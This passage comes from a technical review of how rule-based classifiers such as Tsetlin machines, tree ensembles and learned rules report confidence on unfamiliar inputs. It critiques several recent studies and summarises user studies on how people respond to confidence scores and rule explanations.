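| Vehicle convoy | 0.02–0.12 | 3.80–3.90 |
| Network traffic | 0.002–0.09 | 1.63–1.77 |

The ranges are far apart in every case. De Bernardi and colleagues list no missed changes or false alarms for the full method in any comparison, although they mention some false alarms in the text for the version that examines one new group at a time.

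Large groups make this task much easier. Suppose that 30% of familiar inputs match a rule. In groups of 5,000, that share has a standard deviation of about 0.65 percentage points, so a group in which 35% match stands out clearly. A single input either matches the rule or doesn't, and neither result would be surprising.

The other methods in the comparison also did well on groups. Nearest neighbours, a support vector machine and a random forest made no errors when given the same match counts, though all three had learned from examples of the new conditions. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct familiar data, detected every group from the new conditions and raised false alarms for 3.3% to 4% of the familiar groups.

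The results were much worse on single inputs, where the methods used the original features instead of rule matches. The autoencoder missed 61.7% of the new network traffic, and an unsupervised nearest-neighbour method missed 94%. De Bernardi and colleagues attribute the improvement on groups to rule matches. But they changed the features and the number of inputs at the same time, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. Averaging the original features over 5,000 inputs might have worked just as well. They also give no error rates for their own method on single inputs.

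The method can update its result after every new input by adding that input to the group and dropping the oldest one, but the result still describes the group as a whole. Even when the new inputs came from one of the least similar sets of engines, the group needed at least 200 of them before one of the main measures left its normal range, so a single strange reading would go unnoticed.

This is different from a classifier becoming less confident in a particular answer. On the two least similar sets of engines, the rule-based classifier missed more than 99.8% of the approaching faults, compared with 22% on the engines it was trained on. The separate monitoring step detected that conditions had changed, but De Bernardi and colleagues do not report whether the classifier's confidence fell. The distance does not show this either, because it grows whether the new inputs match fewer rules or more.

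They also warn that simplifying the rules, though it may make them easier to read, can make changes in the data harder to detect. With fewer features, the rules become more general and match more often, so the pattern of matches contains less information.

Rules can also supply knowledge that the training data do not state explicitly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) combines a neural perception system with a knowledge base written in logic. Such a knowledge base might state that stop signs are red and have eight sides, so a blue one would count as strange. These rules check the output of a neural network, so they provide no evidence about the confidence of a rule-based classifier.

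### Image benchmarks

Trees have come closer than other rule-based models to a full test on the standard image benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection, which treat one image collection as familiar and others as unfamiliar. *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) records which leaf an image reaches in each of 500 trees. An image's score is the average share of trees in which it and another test image reach different leaves. Familiar images tend to spread over many leaves, while unfamiliar ones tend to reach the same few, so they score lower.

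With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, the average AUROC over six unfamiliar collections was 0.991, compared with 0.901 for the softmax confidence of a large neural network. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.942 and 0.755.

However, the trees worked on features that an autoencoder had extracted from the photographs. In the CIFAR experiments, the autoencoder trained for 3 passes on the familiar photographs and 30 passes on each test collection, so the method had access to the unfamiliar images before it had to detect them.

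The score also depends on the other images in the test. Shen and colleagues compared images in random batches of 500 from each collection. One picture of noise among 499 ordinary photographs would probably reach leaves that few of the others reached, so it would score high and look familiar.

Their theory also has a gap. According to one theorem, the score is exactly zero if the test inputs occupy a region separate from the training data. But suppose the training values of two features lie between 0 and 10, and a tree splits the first feature at 5. The inputs (2, 100) and (8, 100) are both far outside the training data, yet they reach different leaves.

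Shen and colleagues also trained trees on randomly shuffled labels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.995, almost the same as the 0.994 with correct labels. Trees trained on random labels are useless as classifiers, so the score reflects how the trees divide up the space of inputs rather than confidence in a class. The labels did matter for STL-10, a collection similar to CIFAR-10, where shuffling them reduced the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.539.

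No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a Tsetlin machine's confidence on a standard OOD benchmark. The tests of FERL, the fuzzy-rule method from 2026, used tabular data with values outside the training range or with one class left out. Helin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, but only to classify familiar photographs.

Researchers could extend that experiment fairly easily by testing the trained machine, and a neural network trained on the same encoded images, on house numbers and noise. They would need to report the AUROC as well as average confidence, because the machine's normalised scores were often low even on familiar photographs.

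## What can a user conclude from a rule-based model's confidence?

A user can conclude from a confidence score only what someone has tested on similar inputs. When Helin and colleagues kept only the CIFAR-10 predictions with a score of at least 0.6, about 93% were right, but that figure applies to photographs from the same collection. For inputs from elsewhere, a user needs more evidence, such as labelled examples from the new conditions or the rules behind the answer.

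### Estimating where a rule fails

Because a rule's output is only true or false, Kim trains a second model to predict the rule's mistakes. Kim tested this on the rule described earlier, which RIPPER learned from wireless signals that covered only a limited range of the reading C1. That rule outputs true whenever another reading, C2, is at most −53.

Kim then took 500 labelled examples from a region where C2 was below −60, recorded which of the rule's answers were wrong, and trained a Gaussian process on those errors. For each input $x$, the Gaussian process estimates a number $g(x)$ and how uncertain that estimate is. The sigmoid function converts $g(x)$ into the rule's error rate. Far from all 500 examples, $g(x)$ returns to 0, which corresponds to an error rate of 50%, and its uncertainty is high.

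The system keeps the rule's answer when $g$ is clearly negative and reverses it when $g$ is clearly positive. In one setting, it abstains when $g$ is between −1 and 1 (an error rate between 27% and 73%) or when the uncertainty is high. On a random half of the whole data set, accuracy rose from about 50% to 80% when the system abstained on half of the predictions, and to as much as 90% when it abstained on 60%.

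Much of this improvement probably comes from the new labels. Any C2 below −60 satisfies the rule's first condition, so the rule predicts yes for all 500 examples. It is wrong on exactly those whose correct answer is no, so a model that predicts its errors is in effect a new classifier for that region. The test sample was a random half of the data, so it should also contain about half of the 500 examples.

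The method needs labels because finding a mistake requires comparing the prediction with the correct answer. Without labelled examples from a region, the Gaussian process can still support abstaining there, but it provides no basis for accepting any prediction. A user with 500 labels could also retrain the rules on them, but Kim does not test this.

Kim also compared the method with SelectiveNet, a neural network with an extra output that determines whether it answers. The task was to separate dogs from everything else in CIFAR-10. Training used only dogs and vehicles, while the test included cats, horses and other animals. This time the error model learned from 1,000 images held back from the training set, so it had no labelled examples of the other animals.

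The two methods performed about equally well on this test. The error model tended to do better when the systems declined few images, and SelectiveNet when they declined many. On familiar kinds of image, the error model reached at least 95% of SelectiveNet's accuracy. It was also much quicker to adjust, because SelectiveNet needed another 500 minutes of training for each new share of images it was set to accept. However, the classifier paired with the error model was a neural network here, so the comparison provides no evidence about rule-based classifiers. Both networks trained for only 10 passes, compared with 300 in SelectiveNet's original code.

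### When the rules and the confidence come from different models

In *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025) trained two Tsetlin machines side by side on records of 250 companies. An ordinary machine with four clauses provided the rules, and a probabilistic one, which received the same feedback, provided the confidence. They used three features of each company, including competitiveness, each rated negative, average or positive.

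The ordinary machine was 98.4% accurate on the training data. Abeyrathna and Hafver summarised its clauses in one rule: predict bankruptcy if competitiveness is negative, and no bankruptcy otherwise. They ran the twin 100 times on each company and called a prediction confident if at least 80 runs agreed. The twin was wrong about 54 companies, and 52 of those predictions were not confident. All 196 correct predictions were confident.

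That looks like an ideal warning signal, but the two machines disagreed about companies with average competitiveness:

| Competitiveness | Companies | Bankruptcies | Ordinary machine's rule | Twin's usual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 103 | 103 | Bankruptcy | Bankruptcy |
| Average | 56 | 4 | No bankruptcy | Bankruptcy |
| Positive | 91 | 0 | No bankruptcy | No bankruptcy |

The 52 low-confidence companies were the ones with average competitiveness that stayed solvent. The ordinary machine's rule classified them correctly, although the twin did not. That rule made four errors, all on companies that went bankrupt. A user who followed the rule and reviewed every low-confidence case would therefore have checked 52 correct answers and found none of the four errors.

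The twin's low confidence did not reflect a shortage of data either. Of the 56 companies with average competitiveness, 52 stayed solvent, which would justify a confidence of about 0.93 in "no bankruptcy". The twin's confidence was lower because one of its clauses voted for bankruptcy for almost every company, and for these companies that vote usually cancelled the only vote against.

Even the one-line rule only approximates the ordinary machine. If a company has average competitiveness and no positive ratings, one clause votes for bankruptcy and one against. If competitiveness is negative but management risk is rated positive, no clause matches. The net vote is zero in both cases, so any fixed way of breaking ties would give both companies the same prediction, but the one-line rule gives them different ones. It also doesn't show that the machine has conflicting evidence about the first company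 and none about the second.

Abeyrathna and Hafver acknowledge that showing predictions and uncertainty together can cause confusion, so they trained a third machine to explain the uncertainty. It linked low confidence to average competitiveness. They propose that an expert review these cases, 20.8% of the total, and that the model then learn from the expert's decisions.

To simulate this, they assumed an expert who always answers "no bankruptcy" for average companies, and added 500 examples labelled that way. Accuracy rose to nearly 99.5%. But the original rule would score 99.47% on 750 examples if it made only the same four errors, so the machine may not have improved.

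A simpler remedy is to calculate the confidence from the clauses the user sees, as Helin and colleagues do with the class sum. The score may still be wrong, but the user can trace it to particular votes.

### Searching for an input with a chosen confidence

TRUST, the recourse method in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, looks for the smallest change to an input that turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one with a chosen confidence. If $M(x')$ is the probability of the favourable class for a changed input $x'$, the method solves

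$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |M(x') - \tau| \le \epsilon$$

where $d$ is the distance from the original input, $\tau$ is the target and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. The experiments used $\epsilon = 0.1$, so a target of 0.85 allows anything from 0.75 to 0.95. The search tries 300 inputs and uses the results so far to choose each new one.

One example concerns a 56-year-old breast cancer patient with cancer in nine lymph nodes. An important clause for predicting survival beyond five years requires an age of at most 73 and at most four affected nodes. The search reduced the number of nodes to four with a target of 0.5, and to two with a target of 0.85. Both inputs satisfy the clause, but in the Probabilistic Tsetlin Machine the limit has a probability of about 0.225 of tightening to three nodes. If it does, the clause still matches the input with two nodes but not the one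 with four.

Such a search depends on the model being less confident away from real data. Suppose a bank refuses a 22-year-old, and its model has an open-ended rule that approves anyone with at least ten years in the same job. The smallest change that reaches the target might be to raise the applicant's time in the job to ten years. No 22-year-old in the training data has worked that long, but the rule still matches. If the model gave unseen combinations a score near 0.5, a target of 0.85 would exclude this one.

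A target of 0.5 would have the opposite effect. If a machine's scores return to 0.5 outside its training data, as in the half-moon test, every region out there meets the target, so the target does not keep the search away from those regions.

The formal description of TRUST allows changes to be limited to those that are plausible and that a person could make. No such limits are described for the experiments, which minimise only the size of the change and the gap from the target confidence. In the medical example, this leads to advice to have fewer affected lymph nodes, which nobody can act on. Keeping each feature within its training range would still allow combinations of values that do not appear in the training data.

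The search also sometimes missed its target confidence. On the breast cancer data, a target of 0.5 produced an average confidence of 0.88, with input changes almost three times as large as those for a target of 0.85. For the higher target, adding slight noise to the suggested inputs never changed the predicted class on three of the four data sets. This stability in the model's output does not establish that a real person with those features would have the predicted outcome.

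### What readable rules add

A user of a rule-based model can list the rules that matched an input and check what range of inputs each one covers. The clause about lymph nodes has no lower age limit, so it would match a five-year-old. Kim's rule treats a C2 of −60 and a C2 of −600 identically. A user could not learn either fact from a confidence of 0.95, and such facts would be hard to find in a neural network's weights.

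Users can't tell from the rules alone what the training data covered, as the missing values of C1 in Kim's example show. Printing each matching rule with the range of its training examples would let the user compare the input with that range. This takes little extra work for a handful of rules, but much more for the thousands of clauses in the CIFAR-10 machine.

A matching rule can also rest on a spurious feature, one that was correlated with the right answer in training but is not a reason for it. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine mainly for its sickest patients, and a learner derives the rule "if the image comes from a portable machine, predict pneumonia". The rule may be 95% precise at that hospital. At a clinic that has only portable machines, it predicts pneumonia for every patient with the same confidence, and no feature is outside the range seen in training. A rule has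 an advantage over a score alone because a doctor can read it and object to it. But the doctor can do this only if they know how the hospital uses its machines.

### How people respond to confidence and rules

All of this helps only if people act on what they see. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications, most of them with help from a random forest. High confidence made participants more likely to follow its predictions, whether or not these were right:

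| Prediction | Confidence | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | 85% and 90% |
| Correct | Low | 44%, 56% and 71% |
| Wrong | High | 73% and 85% |
| Wrong | Low | 72% |

Participants followed each confident but wrong prediction more often than any correct prediction with low confidence. Confidence was misleading in the selected cases, because only two of the four confident predictions were right, compared with three of the four others. But an overconfident model is misleading in the same way on unfamiliar inputs. Some participants also saw an if-then rule for each prediction, with its precision and the share of cases it covered. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of assistance.

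Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, found a similar result for rules in a study of 179 people. Each participant judged four loan predictions, two of them wrong, before and after seeing an explanation. Participants rated rules as the most satisfying explanations and the easiest to understand, but rules did not significantly increase the number of correct decisions. Counterfactual explanations, which show what change would alter the prediction, were the least popular but raised the number of correct decisions by 0.31 out of four.

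In both experiments, a separate program wrote the rules to describe a random forest's behaviour, so participants never saw a model that consisted of readable rules. The results still suggest that people can like a rule without making better decisions because of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations on a different task. After participants saw the explanations, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

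Abeyrathna and Hafver hypothesize that people decide better when they also get an explanation of the uncertainty, but they did not test this on anyone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and their own ratings of how much they relied on the AI did not differ significantly either. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%, while confidence was not a strong predictor of switching.

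Better calibration does not guarantee better decisions. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. People's decisions followed the forecasts more closely only when the calibrated probabilities were also corrected for the way people perceive probabilities. Under their formula, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so the display has to exaggerate high probabilities to have the intended effect.

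People can learn to correct a misleading score if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge whether an AI was right from its confidence alone, and revealed the answer after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the AI was less accurate at higher confidence, participants' accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of them failed to learn the pattern. Some of the models described earlier were more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which is the harder pattern to learn. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare in ordinary use, so a user may never get 50 of them with prompt feedback.

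The reason for low confidence also matters to people. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed clinicians about AI systems that prescribe drugs. When the uncertainty came from competing options, 15.3% wanted the system to abstain and 71.0% wanted a summary of the options. When it came from a lack of knowledge, 46.9% wanted it to abstain and 36.9% the summary. These are stated preferences, but they support reporting conflict and ignorance separately, as FR3 does.

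The experiments closest to the problem of unfamiliar inputs used linear models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. A few apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who saw the formula were less likely to correct these errors, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. In a later experiment, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.
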